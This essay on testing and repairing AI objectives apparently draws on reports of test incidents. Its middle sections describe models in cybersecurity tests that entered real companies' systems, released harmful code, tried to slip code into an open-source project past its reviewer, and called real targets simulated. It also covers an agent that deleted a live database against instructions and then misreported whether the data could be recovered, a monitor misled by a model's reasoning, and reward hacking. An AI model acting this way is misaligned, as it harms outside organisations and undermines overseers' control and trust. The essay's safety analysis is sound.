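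Another agent earned reward by chopping down trees, which grew back faster when more of them were left. While it was unskilled, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" both required getting better at chopping. Once it was skilled enough for the difference to matter, it usually cut down every tree, and it earned almost no reward for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably. When the researchers changed the rules so that trees could not grow back once all were gone, it drove them extinct. Tests on the current version of a system may therefore miss a difference between the learned goal and the intended one that appears only when the system improves.

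The testers should next build at least one case for each rival goal in which it and the intended goal require different actions. Ideally, each case differs from the training cases in only one way, as with the permeable wall. The testers should write down the right answer beforehand, because the training data may not settle it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Whether that was a failure depends on whether the designers cared about shape or colour.

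The system must also be able to do the right thing in the new case, because otherwise a failure is weak evidence about its goal. Shah and colleagues count a system as capable of a task if a little extra training or a better prompt gets it to do the task well.

Finally, the test cases need weights that reflect expected harm. Suppose a railway agent may have learned to minimise recorded delay, which conflicts with what people want in two kinds of case. In this invented example, the agent cancels a train that should have run late about 100 times a year, at a loss of 1 each time. About once in ten years, it could cause a collision, at a loss of 100,000. If the agent has learned this goal, the expected yearly loss is 100 from cancellations and 10,000 from collisions. A test set that copied everyday frequencies would contain a thousand cancellation cases for every collision case, although collisions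 account for 99 per cent of the expected harm.

The results need the same weights, since one failure in the collision case should outweigh a thousand passes elsewhere. A pass rules out only the rival goals that would have made the system act differently in that case, and the number of trials without a failure limits how confidently we can rule them out.

### What detectors of unfamiliar inputs catch and miss

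Nobody can build a test for every rival goal, so developers often add a detector to flag inputs that look unlike the training data. Many detectors examine either an ordinary classifier's internal description of the input or its confidence in its answer. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither approach tests whether the input comes from a different source.

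A classifier learns only the features that help to separate its categories. One that has learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a cat if the aeroplane shares the features it uses for cats. Researchers trained a small network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance-based detector could spot dogs. A random dog picture got a higher alarm score than a random familiar picture 53.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its internal descriptions of them overlapped.

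With larger networks, they also trained a separate classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real detector would not have the unfamiliar examples. Even this classifier could not cleanly separate the harder sets of unfamiliar images from the familiar ones, because the network had discarded the necessary information. Where the network had kept that information, choosing the most relevant features improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best features for one set of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, and nobody knows in advance which kind will turn up.

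Confidence has a different weakness. It can flag an ambiguous picture of a familiar kind, but it misses an unfamiliar picture that the classifier confidently mislabels. Li and colleagues argue that larger models, more data and groups of separately trained models don't fix the underlying mismatch. D'Amour and colleagues are more positive about such groups, citing earlier work in which the groups detected unfamiliar inputs well. These views are compatible, since a detector can catch many unfamiliar inputs and still miss those its models confidently get wrong.

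A simple check of distance from the training data can still be useful. It could have flagged the robot policies that always fell in Singh's 2026 audit, because they were so far from that data.

Even a perfect detector would miss a familiar input whose consequences have changed, because it examines only the input and not what happens when the system acts on it. The scheduling assistant might receive the same request before and during a pandemic, and the same two trains may approach the same junction after engineers have removed its locks. The reverse happens when a new camera makes every picture look strange but doesn't change the harm a wrong answer would do.

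To catch these cases, people can list the conditions that held throughout training and limited the harm from mistakes, such as working locks or a database that was only a copy. They can check the list before each new use and rerun the separating tests if any condition has changed. Shah and colleagues point out that training always has many such constant conditions, including the absence of a major world war, so the list has to start with the ones whose loss would do the most damage.

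## Find out whether the system recognises real stakes and acts on them

An agent that runs commands and uses the internet can come across signs that a database is live or that a company really exists. If it works alone for hours, nobody else may be watching for them. The agent may fail to recognise that the stakes are real, or it may recognise this and carry on anyway. Anyone judging an agent has to find out which failure occurred, because better information helps with the first but does little for the second.

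### What practice environments teach

Developers train and test agents largely in practice environments, such as imitation websites, copied databases and small networks of machines set up for an exercise. Everything the agent can reach belongs to the exercise, so nothing it does there hurts anyone. This training therefore can't distinguish the goal "solve the task" from "solve the task without harming outsiders", just as the CoinRun levels couldn't distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the wall.

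Practice also gives the agent a good reason to expect another imitation. Suppose 9,999 in every 10,000 environments it encounters are imitations, and it then sees something that is 100 times as likely on the real internet as in an imitation. The odds that it is in an imitation fall from 9,999:1 to about 100:1, so it should still be about 99 per cent sure that it is in one. But after three independent signs of that strength, the odds are about 100:1 that the internet is real. The agent's history of practice can therefore justify dismissing one such sign, but not hundreds.

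Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found in its training records that models sometimes justify bad behaviour by saying that nothing around them is real. This happened in about 0.025 per cent of the training episodes of one model, Claude Mythos 5, mostly when it was operating imitation websites and applications. Design flaws made some of those tasks impossible to complete. In one episode, the model noted that buying a ticket with a colleague's credit card might be financial misuse, then bought it on the grounds that it was in a sandbox. It was in a sandbox, so nobody lost any money. Anthropic suggests that so much practice in simulations may lead models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure.

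### Seven runs that reached real organisations

In July 2026 Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests in which a model could have reached the internet. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a security test (Semafor, *OpenAI agent hacks another AI startup in security test*, 2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs and three models. In September Anthropic added a fourth, a single run from January 2026 that its review had missed. By then it had searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

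Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that rate is weak evidence of the models' caution, because it includes runs that may never have given a model the chance to attack a real system. How often a model holds back once it has reached a real system matters more.

All seven runs were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the model has to find secret information on a fictional organisation's machine. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, and set no limits on where they could look. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the machines connected to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* carries a correction on this point, because the models did not have to "escape" from anything. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally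 block hacking, as is standard in such tests.

| Model | Runs | What it concluded about its target | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | 1 | Part of the exercise | Tried to give up eight times, then entered an outside system and read one person's private information |
| Opus 4.7 | 4 | A real company, but included in the exercise | Carried on, copying user data and, in one run, deleting an account |
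| Mythos 5 | 1 | Simulated | Released harmful code that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered one company's database |
| Internal research model | 1 | Simulated at first, later real | Entered one outside system, then stopped |

Early in its run, Mythos 5 reasoned that if the internet was real, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the machines showed the year as 2026. The year really was 2026, but a model's training data end some time before people use it, so the correct date can look like the future. In a later test, a model argued that dates on the real internet would have been in 2025. Mythos 5 kept to its conclusion even when outside systems began to run its code, and took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

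The research model took more care. After the exercise shut down its target, the model tested at length whether the internet was real and found evidence both ways. For instance, it recognised genuine security certificates, but some replies came back faster than seemed possible. It concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet. Hundreds of actions later, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of bounds and stopped.

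In July Anthropic found this encouraging because the research model was the newest of the three, and its behaviour fitted the idea that more advanced models respond better. But Anthropic warned against concluding much from three cases. In September it replayed the run from the moment the model recognised the company. The model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of the replays, so the original outcome may have been lucky.

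Even with a low stopping rate per attempt, the model might eventually have stopped. If each stretch of ten actions gave an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping, the model would have a 43 per cent chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 95 per cent chance within about 530. If the decisions depend on one another, as they would if the model kept returning to the same argument, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

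### Not knowing, and knowing but carrying on

One way to separate the two failures is to change the evidence given to the model and see whether its actions change. Anthropic did this by restarting runs from a chosen point with edited evidence. For Opus 4.7, Anthropic chose points where the model was dealing with the real company.

| Evidence added | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's systems |
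|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice on the system forbidding access | 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made no difference, because Opus 4.7 already believed it. When researchers asked whether the company was real, it said yes 89 per cent of the time. It also said 75 per cent of the time that it had permission, but when they asked who had given that permission, it always conceded that nobody had. It could therefore work out that it had no permission, but it questioned this or who owned the system unprompted in only 1.5 per cent of replays. To recognise the stakes, an agent has to know that its target is real and ask whether the owner agreed to take part.

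The results for Mythos 5 are more worrying. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run without its context, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly acknowledged such a sign in only 1 per cent of its actions. So it could recognise the real internet, but something about the run kept it from doing so.

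At one replay point, just before the model committed to releasing the code, researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the internet might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But the model took steps beyond the exercise about 45 per cent of the time with or without the evidence. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from releasing the code by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated place to release the code in 22 per cent of replays.

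Mythos 5 behaved as if a possible harm counted for almost nothing until it was certain. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was a real outside system at 5 per cent. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead, it called that figure a lazy hedge, lowered it to 1 or 2 per cent, and argued that its next step was harmless in itself. Under the cut-off formula for unequal errors, it should stop at a 5 per cent chance if attacking a real organisation is more than 19 times as bad as abandoning an exercise, and at a 1 per cent chance if the attack is more than 99 times as bad, which it surely is. In similar exchanges, the model withdrew its admission of possible harm 56 per cent of the time and stopped or scaled back its actions only 7 per cent of the time.

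It can also be hard to tell ignorance from indifference. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed itself to the plan, it acknowledged this in about 88 per cent of its answers. The share had fallen to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was close to zero when the model released the code, around action 1,400. Someone who looked only at the release would conclude that the model didn't know of the danger, even though it had admitted it more readily before investing more than a thousand actions in the plan.

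Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its surroundings simulated, the tools' descriptions suggested that the model registered those surroundings as real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the tools can produce false descriptions.

### A false instruction, a faulty test or the model

The false instruction explains why the models began by assuming a simulation, and in July Anthropic called that belief arguably reasonable. An agent that trusts its operators should start with even longer odds against being on the real internet. If we raise those odds to a million to one in the earlier calculation, the agent would need four strong signs instead of three. Longer odds therefore don't explain why the models dismissed hundreds of signs, and they can't explain the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which realised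 that the company was real.

A second set of tests shows that such behaviour can occur without this instruction. *Incident Report*, published in August 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and to deceive the person who reviewed it. The reviewer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

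According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), the Mythos 5 actions came from 9 of that model's 43 runs. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and reused material left by earlier ones, so 21 per cent can't be taken as a general rate.

Both sets of tests included tasks that were very hard or impossible. In two of Anthropic's incidents, the model could no longer reach its target, and a fault kept the early Opus 4.6 from giving up. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to overstep their limits, but this can't be the whole explanation, since some agents did so even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

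The faulty test set-up was a cause of the harm, because no outsider could have been hurt if the machines had been isolated as intended. Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, describes the incidents as mainly a failure of containment. But the set-up doesn't explain why different models behave differently in it. Anthropic gave several models the transcript of the Mythos 5 run, up to the decision to release the code. All of them had the same instruction, connection and evidence, but on the next turn Mythos 5 held back about 23 per cent of the time, while Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 always held back. Opus 5 isn't simply a cautious model, because it almost never held back at a similar point in the research model's run.

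These differences presumably come from training, but nobody has shown which part causes them. Anthropic looked for a single cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and didn't find one. Excuses based on a simulation became rarer as training went on, so training was not obviously rewarding them.

Two of the company's experiments do change the training itself. In one, researchers took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and gave it more practice at respecting boundaries, including impossible tasks where only accepting failure earned a reward. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this copy averaged 2.8 and the finished Mythos 5 averaged 4.1. In the other, a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flawed scores carried out a simulated attack in 38 per cent of runs, while none of the eight ordinary models did. Training can therefore make this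 kind of behaviour more or less likely. Neither experiment tests whether long experience of harmless practice environments produces it, so that remains conjecture.

### How Anthropic's judgement changed

In July, Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the model in a test). On 31 August, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. By 9 September, the company had concluded that its earlier account relied too heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed. It now calls the faults biased reasoning and recklessness, and is most concerned about Mythos 5.

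Anthropic still found no sign in its four incidents that a model was pursuing a goal of its own or coordinating with other agents, and it still regards the faults as worse cases of known problems. The September account deserves more weight than the July one because it rests on experiments. But Anthropic is judging its own products, and it used its own models to grade many of the results. It has agreed to give METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, wide access to the transcripts and its staff.

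Outside experts disagree about what to emphasise. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell argues that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, is more worried about the models. He points out that several developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent such behaviour and have still failed. In CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, describes the early Opus 4.6 as "fundamentally confused" about its situation.

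Cappos's description fits that run well, because the model had tried to stop and nearly always took its targets for part of the exercise. It fits Mythos 5 less well, because evidence changed what that model said more than what it did. Mitchell is right that people set the task and left the connection open, but her remark doesn't cover tests in which nobody asked for hacking. When Anthropic gave models ordinary programming tasks that they couldn't finish without crossing the boundary of a simulated sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59 per cent of runs and the older Sonnet 4.6 in 70 per cent. A newer model, Mythos 5.1, never tried.

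### A deleted database and simulated nuclear crises

An agent can also do damage in everyday work. In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a programming agent from Replit when the agent deleted his project's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. By his account, he had told it to make no changes. Afterwards, the agent wrote that it had panicked when a query returned nothing, and wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically keep development databases separate from live ones.

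Lemkin had forbidden changes of any kind, so the agent could have obeyed without knowing that the database was live. Its talk of panic is poor evidence of what went wrong, because Anthropic came to regret trusting that kind of self-description. Programmers wipe and rebuild test databases all the time, so the agent may have learned the habit in training, though that is also conjecture. We can't tell from the incident alone whether the agent mistook the database for a test copy or recognised that it was live and deleted it anyway.

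Simulated nuclear crises state the stakes explicitly, so a model can hardly miss how large they are. In an early experiment, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models run simulated countries, eight at a time. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The researchers suggested that the models may have learned this from writing on international relations, which may focus more on how conflicts escalate than on how they calm down. They did not test the idea, and the models are now several generations old.

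*AI Arms and Influence*, a 2026 paper by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, reports a newer version in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played opposing leaders in 21 games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model gave in to its opponent, even when losing badly. The models reasoned at length about each move, so a lack of information about the danger probably doesn't explain their choices. But a model that knows a missile launched in a game kills nobody may simply be playing to win. The games don't show what the same model would advise if it believed the missiles were real, or whether its training data made it more aggressive.

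### How to test another system

A test of this kind should measure what the system does and treat what it says as a separate result. The distinction also matters for automatic monitors. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through a monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions. It flagged only about 1 per cent of the actions, because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about half. With the research model, by contrast, the monitor detected the harm only when it could read the model's own account of it. A record is therefore worth checking both with and without the system's explanations.

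Testers can also give the system permission to stop. When Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty if it gave a valid reason, the model always did so within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. When the test started from a later point, where the model was debating whether the internet was real, it stopped within ten turns only 40 per cent of the time. A system that accepts the offer was probably persisting because it had no alternative. If it refuses, its tendency to persist is stronger and needs closer examination.

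Tests should vary how long before the dangerous act a warning appears, because its effect can fade quickly. Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 that only the systems named in its task were within bounds. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but 40 per cent of the time after three more turns of its own work. A warning at the start of a run that lasts for hours may therefore do little, even if the system obeys it perfectly in a short test.

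Further experiments on the open-source attack, published on 23 October 2026, support the same conclusion. In replays from one point before the attack, Mythos 5 launched it 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Infobae reports that the rate fell from 83 to 13 per cent when Anthropic added a warning about harm to real people to the model's own notes before the attack began. After the attack had started, the model stopped in only 2 per cent of replays, or 5 per cent when researchers added explicit evidence that it was dealing with real developers.

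AISI's results were worse. According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, telling the model that its target was a real person outside the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. It isn't clear why the two findings differ. Mythos 5 may give more weight to its own notes than to information from elsewhere, so testers should try putting the same warning in several places.

The hardest problem is that a safe test has no real stakes, and a capable system may detect this. In a simulated version of the capture-the-flag exercise, Mythos 5 did something seriously harmful in 82 per cent of runs, Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 per cent. In every harmful run, the model had correctly described its surroundings or the people in them as fake. Good behaviour is just as hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports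 that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect the test.

Replays of real incidents partly avoid this problem, because most of the evidence in them came from the real internet. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1, one of the most careful models it tested, at the decisive moments of three of its incidents. The model held back about 75 to 85 per cent of the time and went ahead in the remaining trials. These figures are rough because each trial covered only one turn and began with another model's actions.

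## Repair the objective and the training data

When the checks find a fault, the first repair to try is adding the missing failures to the training data. The next repairs, in order, are giving the worst cases more weight, treating the written score as evidence about the true objective, and patching failures one at a time. Weighting comes after adding data because extra weight on the worst cases does nothing until the data contain some. Patching comes last because a patch usually can't be written until something has gone wrong.

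### Add failures to the data

Singh's audit could not show whether the missing falls had caused the robot policies to fail. Xu, Hu and colleagues ran a more controlled test in *World Models Dream of Success* (2026). They studied world models, which are learned simulators similar to the one Singh audited. Engineers also use these models to choose a robot's actions, so a model that predicts success for bad actions will lead to poor choices. They found this fault in released models and tried to repair it without changing the models' design.

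They produced the failures in four steps:

1. They took a recording of a robot completing a task, such as picking something up and putting it down elsewhere.
2. They kept its actions up to a chosen moment and altered the later ones, for example by loosening the grip, letting go too early or tilting the wrist, with varying severity.
3. They ran the altered actions in a simulator or on a real robot arm and recorded whether the task failed.
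4. They trained the released model further on its original data, the verified failures and the altered runs that had succeeded anyway.

The third step matters because many altered runs don't fail. In the main experiment, on ten simulated tasks, the researchers added 242 failures and 580 successes to the data.

The model gives each series of actions a value, and the researchers counted anything above 0.5 as a prediction of success. They tested it on 484 staged failures kept out of the added training data. A model with the same amount of further training on the original data alone predicted success for 80 per cent of them. The repaired model did so for 30 per cent, and three more repaired copies for 38 to 43 per cent. The chance that the model rated a random success above a random failure rose from 50 to 74 per cent. The repaired model also gave more false alarms, predicting failure for 38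 per cent of the successful runs, up from 31 per cent.

The original data already contained 300 failures in 2,000 records, so a shortage of failures was not the whole problem. When the researchers repeated those 300 more often in training, the model still predicted success for 78 per cent of the test failures. They then used a shorter training run to compare new failures produced by the robot's own control policy with new failures that were staged. Each set had 140 failures, matched task by task, and both were combined with the same 580 successful altered runs.

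| Data added | Failures predicted to succeed | Average value of failures | Average value of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 0.594 | 0.597 |
| The policy's own failures | 67% | 0.545 | 0.559 |
| Staged failures | 47% | 0.463 | 0.587 |

A repair should mainly lower the values the model assigns to bad actions. Training on staged failures did this, but training on the policy's own failures lowered the values of good and bad actions almost equally.

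Xu and colleagues offer a mathematical reason to expect this. If a record shows only one action in each situation, a model can fit it perfectly using the situation alone. The pneumonia records had this defect, because asthma patients nearly always got intensive care. But if two actions from the same starting point have different outcomes, a model that ignores the action has to rate both the same and can't choose between them better than chance. The experiment doesn't prove that this explains the result, since the two training sets also differed in the type and timing of their failures. One set also had an advantage because its failures were staged in the same ways as those in the test.

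Checking the outcomes mattered. In one version, the researchers labelled every altered run a failure, including the 580 that had succeeded. The resulting model looked better than the properly repaired one on the failures it had trained on, predicting success for 10 per cent of them instead of 17. But it also gave successful actions an average value of only 0.15 and predicted success for 58 per cent of the test failures.

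The repair also worked on a physical arm that picks up a cup. Across two tests, the model's predicted images looked more like success than failure in 27 out of 30 failing runs before the repair, and in 10 after it. In the first test, human raters who didn't know which model had made the predictions also found a drop.

Several problems remained. When the researchers left one type of failure out of the added data, the model sometimes learned nothing about it from the others. With wrist tilts left out, false predictions of success rose from 58 to 70 per cent in one of two test groups. On another set of tasks, the repaired model predicted success for only 2.5 per cent of failures, but it also predicted failure for 99 per cent of successes. Better predictions did not make the robots better at their tasks. In a simulated kitchen, one repaired model opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, compared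 with 28 for the released version.

Repairing the objective and the training data requires somewhere the system can fail safely and a reliable way to detect failures. A robot can drop a cup a hundred times, but a hospital can't send asthma patients home to find out how many die. A railway could crash trains in a simulator if the simulator models crashes accurately.

### Weight the tail

Once the data contain severe losses, training can give them more weight. A common way is to minimise the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss in a chosen percentage of cases with the highest losses. At the 99.9 per cent level, these are the worst 0.1 per cent of cases.

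Plan B earns 2 on most days but loses 10,000 on one day in 2,000. Among its worst 0.1 per cent of days, half are disasters and half earn 2, so its CVaR at that level is a loss of 4,999. Plan A always earns 1, so anyone who knew these figures would choose A. But in a record of 1,000 days, the worst 0.1 per cent is a single day. In 61 per cent of such records, Plan B earns 2 on that day and looks better than A even by its worst case. In the rest, its estimated CVaR is a loss of 10,000, twice the true figure. Giving more weight to the worst days doesn't help if the record contains no disasters, and if it contains very few, the estimate depends on one day.

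Extreme value theory tries to get round this by using the moderately large losses to estimate the very large ones. In the version called peaks over threshold, an analyst picks a high threshold *u* and looks at how far each larger loss exceeds it. For a wide range of distributions, if the threshold is high enough, the chance that such a loss exceeds it by more than *y* is close to

(1 + *ξy*/*σ*)<sup>−1/*ξ*</sup>.

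This is the generalised Pareto distribution. The scale *σ* says how large the excesses typically are, and the shape *ξ* says how heavy the tail is. As *ξ* approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential curve. The analyst estimates both numbers from the excesses and then calculates

CVaR ≈ *u* + *σ*/(1 − *ξ*) × [1 + (*s*<sup>*ξ*</sup> − 1)/*ξ*],

where *s* is the share of cases above the threshold divided by the share one cares about.

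Suppose that losses exceed 100 on 50 of 1,000 days, by 83 on average. For the worst 0.1 per cent of days, *s* is 50. If the shape is 0.4, which gives a scale of 50, the estimated CVaR is about 970. If the tail is exponential (a shape of 0) with the same average excess, it is about 510. All 50 large losses now contribute to the estimate, instead of only the worst one. But the estimate nearly doubles when the shape rises from 0 to 0.4, and 50 observations can't determine the shape very precisely.

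*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) compares this approach with estimating CVaR directly from the sample. The task was to hedge a call option, which gives its buyer the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The seller loses money if the share price rises far above that price, and can protect against this by holding some of the shares. In the simulation, the share price started at 100, the fixed price was 140, and large upward jumps happened about once in ten years. A neural network decided each day for 63 days how many shares to hold.

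The researchers trained two networks to minimise CVaR at the 99.9 per cent level, changing only the kind of estimate used. They tested both on 100,000 ordinary price paths and on 3,000 extreme ones, drawn from the 0.1 per cent on which an unprotected seller would lose the most. The table shows the seller's losses, with gains as negative numbers.

| Loss | Ordinary paths, direct estimate | Ordinary paths, extreme value theory | Extreme paths, direct estimate | Extreme paths, extreme value theory |
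|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −1.31 | −1.31 | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| Median | −0.63 | −0.40 | 16.52 | 9.13 |
| 95th percentile | 6.23 | 6.11 | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Largest | 50.09 | 48.80 | 114.27 | 84.36 |

The two networks performed almost identically on ordinary paths, but using extreme value theory cut the average loss on extreme paths by over 40 per cent. The advantage persisted when the researchers varied the number of training paths from 50,000 to 400,000. Some caution is needed because a sample of 100,000 ordinary paths should include about 100 extreme ones, yet the two networks' largest losses in that sample differ by little more than 1. Pérez Mendoza and Godin also warn against reading the result as an equal reduction in overall risk.

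The experiment was also a favourable case, because the same simulator produced the training and test paths, and even the smallest training set contained about 50 paths from the most extreme 0.1 per cent. Extrapolation works only if the large losses follow the same pattern as the smaller ones. Plan B has no smaller losses to extrapolate from, and a locked railway junction has no minor collisions. A statistical test can reject a badly fitting curve, but passing the test doesn't prove that the curve holds for losses larger than those in the data.

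Both methods also rely on the recorded loss being correct. If a formula gives a train collision a perfect score, collisions will not be in the tail.

### Treat the stated score as evidence

People can stage or weight only the failures they have thought of. For the rest, a system could treat its score as evidence of what its designers want, and act cautiously in situations the score wasn't designed for. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a method for this. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice expects her robot to meet grass and dirt paths, so she writes a score that rewards it for reaching a target quickly and keeping off the grass. The robot then meets lava, which she never considered, and if it follows her score literally, it may drive straight through.

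The proposed method has three steps. It begins with a model of how Alice chose her score. It assumes that she is more likely to write a score the better the behaviour it produces in the environment she had in mind, judged by what she really wants:

chance of writing a score ∝ *e*<sup>*β* × (true value of the behaviour it produces in training)</sup>.

The number *β* describes how good she is at writing scores.

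The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work out which true objectives would have led Alice to write this score. Her environment contained no lava, so an objective that treats lava as deadly would have produced the same behaviour there as one that treats it as harmless. The robot can't infer from her score which of these she holds, so it stays uncertain about lava even as it becomes confident about grass.

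Finally, it chooses a route that does well even under the worst plausible objective. In this invented example, each step subtracts 1 from the reward, and the weight on lava is equally likely to be −10, 0 or +10.

| Weight on lava | Straight across (4 steps, one on lava) | Around (8 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −14 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | +6 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −14 | −8 |

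A robot that maximised average reward would cross the lava despite its uncertainty, because the good and bad possibilities cancel out. Only the robot that plans for the worst case goes around it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds where lava covered 5 per cent of the map. Their cautious robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the score literally, even when it had no lava sensor and had to work from 50 raw measurements of each square. Both robots did worse when software first classified every square as grass, dirt or target. The software sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal robot. The cautious robot did worse because the possible objectives were harder to infer from the software's labels than from the raw measurements. In another test, two sensors had always agreed in training, but only one of them identified a new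 kind of square as the target. The cautious robot went to the target that both sensors identified.

The same caution makes the robot avoid good surprises, so it would walk around an unexpected pot of gold just as it walks around lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expected that asking the designer about such cases would be the key to making the method useful. The objectives the robot considers must also include one close to the true objective. If the robot saw terrain only as amounts of red, green and blue, there might be no simple weighting of those three numbers that describes what Alice wants.

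Later work has mostly kept the central assumption that the designer's score leads to good behaviour in training. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states it explicitly, though it assumes little about the true objective. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes several ways to be cautious, such as planning for the worst case at each step or over the whole route, or comparing each outcome with a familiar one. But Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, point out that the assumption fails in their benchmarks, where the written score produces bad behaviour from the start. The hospital algorithm that predicted spending likewise chose the wrong patients in the setting its designers had in mind, and a system that inferred their goal from the score would have concluded that they wanted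 those patients.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a more philosophical objection to two related methods that infer people's goals from their behaviour. If some human values can't be measured against each other, there is no single true objective to infer, and allowing for uncertainty about which objective people hold doesn't solve that problem. The objection also applies to inverse reward design. It hardly matters in the lava example, because almost everyone would want the robot to avoid the lava, but it matters a great deal when a hospital has to choose between groups of patients. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward wherever both the models and the people judging them are uncertain, instead of trying to infer the true objective, but this doesn't correct errors that everyone is confident about.

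### Patch each failure as it is found

The most common repair is to wait until the system does something wrong and then rule that behaviour out. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that developers can do this by changing either the score or the system's surroundings. If a chess program wins by editing the file that stores the board, they can deduct points for the edit or make the file read-only. Making it read-only is usually safer, because a deduction works only when somebody detects the edit.

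There is good evidence that patches can work. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues automated patching with a method that trains a system on the flawed score, shows people pairs of runs (one by that system and one by a safe older policy), and asks which they prefer. The method then learns a correction to add to the score, mainly by lowering the reward for whatever people disliked, and repeats the cycle. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, it matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a whole new score from people's preferences, with far fewer comparisons. The experiments used simulated preferences, however, so they don't show how well the method works with real people's judgements.

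In *Countdown-Code* (2026), researchers penalised a small language model by a fixed amount whenever they caught it cheating on programming tasks. Larger penalties cut the rate of cheating from 38 to 15 per cent on one separate set of tasks and from 14 to 3 per cent on another. To apply the penalty, the researchers had to know when the model was cheating, which is often difficult to detect.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) looked for ways to score well on tests of AI agents without doing the tasks. Patches stopped almost all of the original tricks. Some of the patched tests also resisted new attacks, but others, including the widely used SWE-bench Verified, remained highly vulnerable. The resistant tests kept the agent away from the scoring software, gave the same score to the same answer every time and accepted answers only in a fixed format. For four of the better-designed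 tests, up to three rounds of attack and repair removed most of the remaining problems.

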